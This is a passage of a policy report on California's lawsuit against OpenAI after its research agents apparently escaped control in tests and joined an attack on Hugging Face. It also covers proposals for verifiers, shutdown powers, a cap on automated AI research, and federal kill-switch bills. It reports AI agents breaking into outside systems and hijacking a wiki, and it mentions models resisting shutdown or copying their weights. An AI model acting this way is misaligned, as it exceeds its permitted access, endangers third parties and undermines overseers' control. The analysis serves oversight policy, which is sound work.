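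The other claim is public nuisance, a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the social value of the tests. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a public nuisance ruling against three manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing its dangers. But lead paint was already poisoning children in identifiable houses, whereas much of the harm in the OpenAI case is a risk of worse attacks in the future.

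The complaint cites a figure that OpenAI itself gave to state investigators, more than 80 losses of control over its agents in tests. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Bonta described Hugging Face as "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The figure counts losses of control, which are not necessarily cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but outsiders cannot tell because OpenAI has not published a full list. The complaint says the company answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted letters.

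The state brings neither claim under SB 53, and the complaint's caption cites only the unfair competition and nuisance statutes. A breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because the unfair competition law treats a violation of another statute as an unlawful practice. But the state would have difficulty accusing OpenAI of failing to report the incident, because the state's own emergency services office had said that it did not qualify.

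California might do better by arguing that OpenAI broke its published safety framework. That claim does not depend on injury, and the penalty can reach $1 million per violation. OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, the same week that one of its teams noticed agents on the internet. But the state would need to identify a particular promise that OpenAI broke, whereas the general laws let it challenge the testing programme as a whole.

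### Penalties and the court order

The complaint asks for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If every reported loss of control is one violation, and there were exactly 80, the calculation is:

80 × $2,500 = $200,000 per defendant

For the two named defendants together, that is $400,000. The Unfair Competition Law does not say what counts as one violation in a case like this, and the choice changes the result enormously:

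| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to run the tests without monitoring | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each automated action in that attack | 17,000 | $42.5 million |

Misleading statements could lead to a much larger penalty. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications. If a court counted each reader of an OpenAI safety page in the same way, the total could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. But a judge may set the penalty below $2,500 per violation, and would probably hesitate to treat a technical safety page like an advertisement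 to patients.

The state also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair practices and give up any resulting profits. These amounts may be hard to calculate, because nobody paid to use the unreleased research model. The state would have to show how unsafe testing contributed to profits from other products, perhaps by letting OpenAI release them sooner.

An injunction, a court order to change how the company operates, could therefore matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI already requires monitoring of models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that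 the alert is false.

OpenAI can now relax these rules if they slow it down or a competitor gets ahead. Under an injunction, it would need the court's permission to do so, and a breach could lead to further penalties or a finding of contempt. The order would bind only OpenAI, and the judge would need technical help to make it precise enough to enforce without locking in today's methods.

### OpenAI's reply

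OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to target one company for a problem that all the major developers have found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said it would continue to cooperate with the attorney general (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

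The first part of this is largely true, since Anthropic and Meta have both found that their systems broke into places they should not have. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and says all three companies reported their incidents months later. OpenAI could use this to argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, though a common problem isn't a legal defence in itself. The state's best answer is that OpenAI fell short of its own standards by not using better monitoring that it had available.

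OpenAI's record on disclosure is mixed. It moved quickly in July and published far more than SB 53 would have required. But its officials knew that agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring and chose not to reveal it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. It acknowledged some other intrusions only after outsiders reported them.

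On September 16 OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for reporting misalignment, behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals or instructions, and published six cases. Any employee can flag an incident, and the company then decides whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports a target of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify an outside victim, have no fixed deadline. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably count as complex.

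### General law and duties set in advance

Bonta compares AI models to cars and toys, whose makers must not endanger people even if the technology is new. The main advantage of general law is that it covers new dangers too. In 2025 California's legislators listed the incidents that developers would have to report, and within ten months a serious incident happened that was arguably not on the list. The Unfair Competition Law has no computing threshold or minimum number of deaths, and it applies to experiments as well as products.

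A lawsuit also gives the state a way to find out what happened. Cal OES has only what a developer puts in its report, but a court can order a company to hand over documents and its managers to testify under oath. This evidence could show what the 80 incidents were and who knew about the warnings in May and June. If the parties settle early, much of it may stay private.

General law may also be harder for the federal government to challenge. The December 2025 federal order targets state AI laws, and it would be odd to list a consumer protection law that covers every business in California as one. An act of Congress could still limit how states apply such laws to AI developers.

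The main drawback of litigation is delay. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, want AI companies to be liable for the harm they cause, but warn that courts could take from a few years to more than a decade to decide such cases. A judgment in 2029 would concern models that OpenAI had long since replaced. The state could ask for a preliminary injunction in the meantime, but it would first have to persuade a judge that it was likely to win.

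General law also gives developers little guidance. A company told only to use "adequate" safeguards learns what counts as adequate when a judge rules on a developer's failure. If a statute had required live monitoring of every test in which a developer removes a model's protections against hacking, OpenAI would have known in May what it had to do, and an inspector could have checked its compliance before anyone was attacked. Such a rule would not catch every new kind of failure, so there is a good case for having both specific rules and general law. Drug companies, for example, need approval before they sell a product and can still be sued afterwards.

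The suit may also discourage companies from disclosing incidents. Much of the state's case draws on OpenAI's own reports, and the figure of 80 came from the company. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. After reading the complaint, another developer's lawyers could reasonably advise their client to disclose less.

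Staying silent is also risky, because California is suing over statements it considers misleading and accuses OpenAI of withholding information. Hugging Face discovered the attack itself, and reporters uncovered the German wiki episode, so a company that hides a break-in may look worse when the victim finds it. But a developer has little reason to disclose an escape that never reaches anyone else's systems, since there is no outside victim to discover it, even though such an escape might be the best warning of a later attack.

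A clear legal duty to report would take that decision away from the company. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting developers combine and anonymize reports, so that the state does not punish those who look for problems. Companies would probably be more candid, but the attorney general could find it harder to build a case like this one from their reports.

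## California's 2026 plan: licensed verifiers, shutdown orders and limits on AI that builds AI

In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on outside auditors for AI, followed by an executive order that brought their deadlines forward. In November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended going much further, with binding safety standards, continuous outside checks on the largest developers, a state power to shut down dangerous models, and limits on using AI to develop more AI. These proposals were still only recommendations in early December.

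### SB 813 and AB 1405

Newsom signed both bills on September 9. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state recognize independent verification organizations, which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), assigns most duties to the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's technology and purchasing departments. The agency must publish application requirements, criteria for choosing verifiers, and a procedure for suspending or removing them, for example after a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity.

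The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and is free from control by the companies it assesses. A developer may pay a verifier at market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. After its first year, a verifier must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding.

SB 813 expressly does not require developers to hire a verifier, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". An early draft gave developers more reason to take part. Under that draft, courts would have presumed a developer had taken reasonable care if a recognized body had certified the model that caused an injury, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which compiles the bill's successive versions. That presumption might have encouraged developers to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law,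 an audit is only one piece of evidence in an injury case.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, applies more widely, to anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law. From January 1, 2029, auditors must join a state registry before offering or carrying out such audits. The public can report misconduct by registered auditors, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not audit a company if they have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

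Legislators loosened one of the independence rules. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit. Auditors who hope to work for a company later may be reluctant to criticize it.

### The September order

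California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on September 18, directed the agency to publish the rules for verifiers by May 1, 2027, instead of SB 813's deadline of January 1, 2028. It also directed the agency to set up the registry by December 1, 2027, instead of AB 1405's deadline of January 1, 2029. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029 because a governor cannot change a date set by statute.

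The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that running the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill.

Newsom also asked the agency to recommend changes to the law by November 16, in consultation with national experts. They had to consider at least four ideas:

- Placing verifiers inside the laboratories of large frontier developers for periodic audits.
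- Requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already produce.
- Requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with a verifier checking regularly that it works.
- Adding a range of loss-of-control incidents to the list that developers must report.

Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included yearly audits and a shutdown requirement. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm about AI, including about cyberattacks by agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the order, Newsom asked only whether a kill switch was feasible and would work, though some headlines said California had mandated one.

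### The November recommendations

The agency's report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", is dated November 16, and Newsom's office released it two days later. Four outside experts advised on it, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They were Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, Rob Reich of Stanford, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. The main proposals would change the law as follows:

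| Subject | Law in early December 2026 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets baseline standards |
| Outside verification | Voluntary | Compulsory, by licensed verifiers, during training, development and deployment |
| Verifiers' findings | No duty to send them to the state | The state receives them unredacted |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 48 hours for most reports |
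| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable even if nobody is hurt |
| Shutdown | No required plan and no specific state power | Tested shutdown plans and a state emergency power |
| AI that develops AI | No specific duty | Quarterly reports on computing power, and a state power to cap it |
| Whistleblowers | New protection for some safety employees | Protection for contractors and former employees too |

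These proposals would replace much of SB 53's reliance on rules that companies write for themselves. Verifiers would turn the state's standards into tests, and developers would have to give them the access to people and information needed to run them. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organization 80,000 Hours, explains that the burden of proof would also shift to the company, which would have to show that it was complying. If it couldn't, a court could stop it from developing models any further until it did. Such an order would threaten a large developer far more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

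In the Hugging Face case, the wider reporting rule would probably also have required OpenAI to tell the state within two days of its first warning sign, about six weeks before the attack. But wider reporting also creates more work. OpenAI alone had more than 80 losses of control, and Cal OES would need staff who could tell a harmless escape from the start of an attack. Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the choices that will shape California's oversight for years.

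The recommendations cover only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job loss or harm to children. CalMatters reports that some coauthors expect the system of credentialed auditors to make those harms easier to evaluate later.

### An emergency under the proposed rules

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco has an unreleased model running hundreds of research agents. One morning a verifier finds that the agents have broken into a cloud provider and are probing the control systems of a power grid. The company's managers think the verifier has misread the logs, and they don't want to interrupt an expensive experiment. If the recommendations were law, the procedure would run roughly like this:

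1. **The company's own plan.** The developer would already have a shutdown protocol that a verifier had checked. Testers would have looked for ways it could fail, such as the model resisting, copying its weights elsewhere, or outsiders getting hold of the controls. If the company used the protocol now and it worked, the state would have no reason to step in.
2. **The report.** The developer would have 48 hours to report the loss of control, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. The state would also receive the verifier's unredacted findings, so it would not depend on the managers' account.
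3. **The decision.** State officials could act if the company refused to. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the trigger as compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control.
4. **The narrowest measure.** Officials would have to choose the least restrictive step that removed the threat. Stopping the research agents might be enough, in which case the company's public chatbot could stay online.
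5. **Immediate effect.** The developer would have to comply at once. It could challenge the order in court and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime.
6. **The end of the order.** The state would lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

The third step is the hardest. At the start of an incident, the evidence may be a few odd log entries that the developer sincerely believes have an innocent explanation. If officials wait until the evidence is compelling, the agents may already have reached the power grid. A lower standard would let officials act sooner, but they would also shut down more systems by mistake.

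A bill could deal with part of this problem by allowing lesser measures on weaker evidence. For example, officials could disconnect the agents from the internet for 12 hours on reasonable suspicion, but would need compelling evidence for anything longer or broader. A short pause in an internal experiment delays the company's work, while withdrawing a public model could disrupt hospitals and businesses across the country.

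Even with these difficulties, a developer would be better protected under California's proposal than Anthropic was in June, because a judge could check whether the stated trigger had been met and whether the order stayed within the proposal's limit on the remedy.

### Models whose weights are already public

The procedure depends on the developer controlling the model. If the developer had published the weights three months earlier and thousands of people had downloaded them, the state could still order it to take down its own copies and stop offering the model as a service. But nobody could switch off a copy on a private server in Poland, and criminals would probably be the last to delete their copies.

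California might also ask cloud companies and sharing platforms to remove the model. Most of them did not develop it, so the Legislature would need to write separate duties for them. Platforms outside California could keep offering it, and a Chinese developer with no business in the state could ignore an order.

For open models, most of the protection would therefore have to come before release, from the baseline standards and the tests during training.

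The Legislature also has to decide what it means to "demonstrate" the ability to shut down a model. If a developer must be able to stop every copy, it can never publish the weights of a covered model, and the shutdown rule becomes a ban on large open models. Lawmakers faced the same problem with SB 1047 and limited key requirements to models under the developer's control. Similar wording would allow open releases, but a company could then escape the shutdown duty for most copies by publishing its model. A better bill would state explicitly which models are too dangerous to publish, instead of leaving that to the definition of a shutdown.

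### Verifiers and the companies that pay them

A developer that dislikes a verifier's findings can hire a different verifier next year, even though SB 813 bans payment by results. Suppose a small verifier earns $12 million of its $20 million annual revenue from one developer. Its fee is the same whether the developer passes or fails, but a harsh report could cost it 60 percent of its revenue when the contract ends.

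Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit that examined the Hugging Face attack, described this problem at a California Senate hearing in October. According to CalMatters, he said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Without lying, an evaluator might agree to a narrower inquiry or phrase a criticism more gently than the evidence deserves.

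The agency suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to verifiers itself. Developers might still pay for the evaluations, but they could no longer choose their verifier or dismiss a strict one. The state would also license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical ability.

Some evidence from pollution auditing suggests this can work. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned environmental auditors to factories, paid them from a central pool, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. The auditors became much less likely to pass factories that were breaking pollution limits, and the factories cut their emissions. Rechecking would be harder in California, because two competent teams may test the same AI model and disagree about how dangerous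 it is, whereas an inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again with the same instrument.

Officials who assign verifiers may also choose badly, for example by picking a specialist in biological weapons to test a model whose main danger is hacking, and that could give the public false confidence. The state could let verifiers qualify for particular kinds of test and then draw at random from those that qualify, so that neither the company nor a political appointee would pick the verifier.

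The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to handle accreditation and funding and to protect independence. It objects that safety claims about AI now rest entirely on companies' own tests or on outside assessors they choose. Such a clearinghouse could hold developers' fees and pay the evaluators, though someone would still have to keep the industry from gaining control of it.

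Another recommendation would fund CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, through a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors. The cluster may be worth funding, but the surcharge would make each extra test more expensive. If companies can negotiate how much testing they buy, they would have a small additional reason to buy less.

### The shortage of evaluators

Wiblin, who strongly supports the plan, accepts that there are not yet enough qualified independent evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth. Hatheway (2026) explains in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that this is because most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, where pay is much higher. Companies also own most of the computing power that serious testing needs.

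If the rules covered six companies and each needed a resident team of 20, California would need 120 specialists, plus state staff able to understand their reports. That is a large number for such a small field, but not an impossible one. The Illinois audits and the White House accord will create demand for the same people.

Verifiers will probably recruit many of these people from the developers themselves. Former employees know where to look for problems, but they may own shares in their old employer or hope to go back. The 12-month rule that legislators removed from AB 1405 therefore matters more, although a strict version could discourage some of the best candidates from becoming auditors.

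The schedule is also tight. If the agency publishes its criteria on May 1, 2027, and recognizes the first verifiers that summer, their first annual reports will not be due until summer 2028. The state could start with a few high-risk tests at each developer and add others as it finds people to run them. That would be better than requiring a full audit from firms that can only check paperwork.

Developers' promises of access could help. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators employee-like access to its systems, according to NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026). A law would stop a company from withdrawing that access after an unwelcome finding, and would also require it of companies that had not promised it.

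### A cap on automated AI research

California's most unusual proposal concerns recursive self-improvement. Developers already use AI agents to write code, design experiments and analyse results. If agents took over nearly all of this work, each generation of models could build the next faster than people could check it. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research.

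Under the recommendations, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI doing AI research. The state could then cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

The effect of a cap would depend heavily on its details. Suppose a company has 1 million AI chips and uses 300,000 of them for automated research. A 10 percent cap would cut this to 100,000. But if the company doubled its total to 2 million chips, the cap would allow 200,000. If better software then doubled the research each chip could support, those 200,000 chips would do as much as 400,000 did before, which is more than the company did with 300,000 before the cap.

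A cap on the share of chips used for automated research therefore provides extra time only if the state keeps lowering it or also limits the total. It would also favour the biggest companies, since a smaller rival with 200,000 chips could use only 20,000 for automated research. A fixed limit on the number of chips would treat large and small companies more evenly, but the state would still have to revise it as software improved.

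Wiblin points out that the law would also have to define AI research so that companies couldn't avoid the cap by renaming the work. An agent that repairs a bug in training software might be doing AI research or ordinary maintenance. Regulators would have to decide whether to count the computing used for experiments an agent orders or only the computing that runs the agent. If a company uses 2 percent of its computing power to run agents and 25 percent for their experiments, its reported share could be 2 percent or 27 percent.

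Fist, Khan and colleagues offer a useful comparison in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, though they write about national policy, not California's plan. They think there is good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much such automation would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. If pacing becomes necessary, they would set risk thresholds in advance. A company that passed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

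They are unsure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they support more transparency about automated research. California could likewise require the quarterly reports first and use the data to set a sensible cap. The reports would be useful even if the most alarming forecasts were wrong. But waiting for several years of data would make little sense if full automation could begin in 2027.

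A cap might push this research out of California. Wiblin doubts that companies could escape the cap in time, because they cannot move all their researchers within months and the state can, within limits, regulate companies based elsewhere that operate there. His argument is strongest if the danger is close, because over five years a company could open a large laboratory in Texas, put its most automated research there and keep only a sales office in San Francisco.

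Research could also shift abroad without any American researcher moving, because a cap could slow OpenAI and Anthropic while a Chinese laboratory carried on. California cannot solve that problem alone, but it could reduce it by setting the cap only when there was specific evidence of danger, and by letting researchers use AI for safety work that did not make models more capable.

### Speech, due process and interstate commerce

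Wiblin expects companies that sue to rely on free speech, the limits of California's power outside its borders, and due process (the constitutional right to fair procedure). The due process argument would probably be the easiest for the state to answer. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors close a surface mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger, because the operator could get a prompt hearing afterwards. California's proposed shutdown power works the same way. The state's defense would be weaker if its courts took months to hear a challenge.

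The strength of the free speech argument depends on the measure. A confidential report on chip use is mainly factual and resembles other business reporting, so it may be safer from challenge than the parts of SB 53 that make companies publish judgements about catastrophic risk. A research cap is less familiar, and a developer could argue that it restricts the creation of protected expression, since a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. California would reply that it was limiting a dangerous use of machines, whatever ideas the research produced.

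A shutdown would also cut millions of people off from a tool they use to read and write. A judge would probably be suspicious if officials acted after the model generated criticism of the governor. An order would be much easier to defend if it were based on evidence of a cyberattack and limited to the system responsible.

The interstate commerce objection would be stronger here than it is against SB 53, which costs large developers little. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so shutting down all its products for a week could cost it about $1.3 billion, much of it from customers outside California. In an emergency, the state could still weigh that loss against the risk of mass casualties. A research cap would be harder to justify, because the state might have to show a judge that a forecast of danger was strong enough to outweigh a large, immediate cost.

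California's legal authority would be strongest over research that companies carry out in the state. Regulating that research would also give developers a legal reason to move their laboratories out of California, even if few could do so quickly.

A shutdown law might also need an exception for federal contracts, like the one in SB 53, if the Pentagon depended on a model. But that exception could leave the state unable to shut down a dangerous model that a federal agency wanted to keep running.

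### The arguments for and against the plan

Critics have good reason to worry about who would hold these powers. CalMatters notes that Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and a future governor might threaten a shutdown to punish a company or win concessions from it. Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department in June show how much a company may offer when officials control its main product. Fist and colleagues warn against creating new regulatory systems that governments are likely to misuse, or rules that put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

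President Trump argues that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that more guardrails would help China, NDTV Profit reports. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports enthusiasm for the White House's hands-off approach among founders and investors in San Francisco. Their businesses could suffer from rules that don't apply to them directly, since a start-up that builds its product on OpenAI's model loses its service if the state shuts that model down.

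The June export order supports part of Trump's claim, because federal officials did force models off the market. But export law does not let them require a tested shutdown plan or place an evaluator in a laboratory. The concern about misuse is a better argument against a badly drafted law than against having any emergency power, since published conditions for using the power, quick court review and a short time limit would restrain a governor.

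The largest developers do not reject the whole plan. Anthropic's global affairs chief, Tino Cuéllar, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for independent assessments and for governments to help pace AI development, though OpenAI wants harmonized rules. A company can sincerely support independent evaluation but oppose a state cap on its research.

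Supporters argue that California may be the only government able to act soon enough. Wiblin says full recursive self-improvement might become possible as early as summer 2027 and could then speed up AI progress by 2 to 20 times. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also argues that it is too early to give up on policy. If Wiblin's forecasts are roughly right, delaying automated research by even a few months could be valuable, because people would have longer to find out whether the new systems were safe.

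Verification and shutdown plans would be useful even on a longer timeline. A resident verifier with full access might have noticed the warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack, and a tested shutdown plan would help even if AI progress slowed.

### Becerra and the legislative calendar

Lawmakers can propose new bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will not be among them because he has won a seat in Congress. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January and has promised to work quickly with the Legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". He has also endorsed standards and independent verification, but Wiblin notes that Becerra did not mention the cap on automated AI research when he welcomed the plan.

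The timing depends on how the Legislature acts:

- **An ordinary bill** passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028.
- **An urgency bill** could take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it would need two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate.
- **A special session** called by the governor could pass a law by simple majority. The law would take effect about three months after the session ended, so a session that finished in late March would produce a law in force by about the end of June.

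Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both houses, so an urgency bill is possible, but supporters could lose only a few votes and might have to drop the cap to pass the rest of the plan. A special session, an idea Newsom raised in September, would make that less likely but would leave little time before the summer that Wiblin is worried about.

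## Proposals for a binding federal law

Several groups in Congress proposed statutes on frontier AI in the second half of 2026. Under the most ambitious proposals, developers would accept binding federal duties in exchange for states giving up some of their power to legislate. Neither chamber had voted on any of them by early December. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

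| Proposal | Who is covered | Who checks | What government could order | State law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Large frontier developers | Verifiers licensed by CAISI | Audits; state attorneys general could also seek injunctions | No state laws on AI development for three years | House discussion draft from June, since narrowed into the FRONTIER Act |
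| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger ones | Auditors, and verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | Suspension of a model's development, release or internal use | No state rules on disclosure, audits or incident reports | In House committee; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and earn $500 million a year | Department of Homeland Security | A slowdown or shutdown | No known preemption | In House committee |
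| AI Emergency Button Act | Sellers of advanced models | The companies themselves | Installing a kill switch, but not using it | No known preemption | Blocked in the Senate on September 16 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | AI developers | The companies themselves | Incident reports | No known preemption | Introduced in the House in late June |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Developers of the most advanced models | Commerce, with its own auditors | Blocking a release, subject to court review | No state enforcement on some catastrophic risks | Stalled in September, with no bill |

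### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act in early June. According to a summary from Trahan's office, licensed verifiers would have audited large developers and judged whether their frameworks reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

Commentators disagreed about how the draft's three-year freeze on state laws would affect SB 53. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) said the draft would leave the state frontier laws alone, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said it could preempt those of California, New York and Illinois. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the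 industry would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

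- **Frontier developers**, which have trained or begun training a model above 10^26 operations, must publish a report with each new model and tell Commerce about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large frontier developers**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.
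- **Very large frontier developers**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also retain a licensed verifier, which reports to Commerce at least every six months.

The bill would fix several weaknesses of SB 53. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, instead of leaving developers to decide how much to promise. Developers would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, a rule that would almost certainly have covered the Hugging Face incident. SB 53 leaves courts to decide how to count violations. The bill would count each day as a separate violation, so a developer that ignored its framework for 100 days could owe $100 million.

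The upper tiers have a gap, however, because a developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier and would not need a framework or an audit, even if it built a very dangerous model for its own use.

Verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. They could multiply the damage a disaster would cause by its probability and compare the result with the benefits. If a model offers $5 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and it fails. Experts would struggle to tell these two probabilities apart, so the result would depend heavily on the verifier's judgement.

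The developer would choose and pay its verifier, which would create the same conflict of interest as in California's plan. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Commerce could revoke the licence of a verifier that passed an unsafe model, but the model might already have caused harm by then.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

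The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk:

1. A provisional order takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the department must justify the order. The department then has 30 days to decide.
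3. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only on the basis of new findings.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

Anthropic had almost none of these protections in June. The secretary would also have to send Congress each order within three days. But until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a similar order under the bill could end before a court could review it on other grounds. Commerce would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

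According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could no longer use export controls for that purpose. However, the June letter to Anthropic cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use its models. A future secretary who wanted to avoid hearings and deadlines could give the same reason, and a court would have to decide whether it was the real one.

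### Kill switches and incident reports

The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). A company that defied an emergency order could owe up to $20 million a day.

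The bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the attack began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Because the revenue test is based on what a system earned in the previous year, it might also exclude a new model in its first months on the market, when people know least about it.

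A simpler bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it. On September 16 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay.

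Paul's concern is a good argument for a high threshold, like the one in Lieu's bill, but not against kill switches for the largest models. Kennedy's bill has a more serious weakness, which is that it relies on the company to act, and in June OpenAI's staff let their tests continue after a warning.

Moran had already introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in late June. The act would require developers to report safety incidents involving their models, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). A reporting law is less ambitious than a shutdown power, but officials are unlikely to use that power well if they don't hear about incidents.

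### The Senate talks

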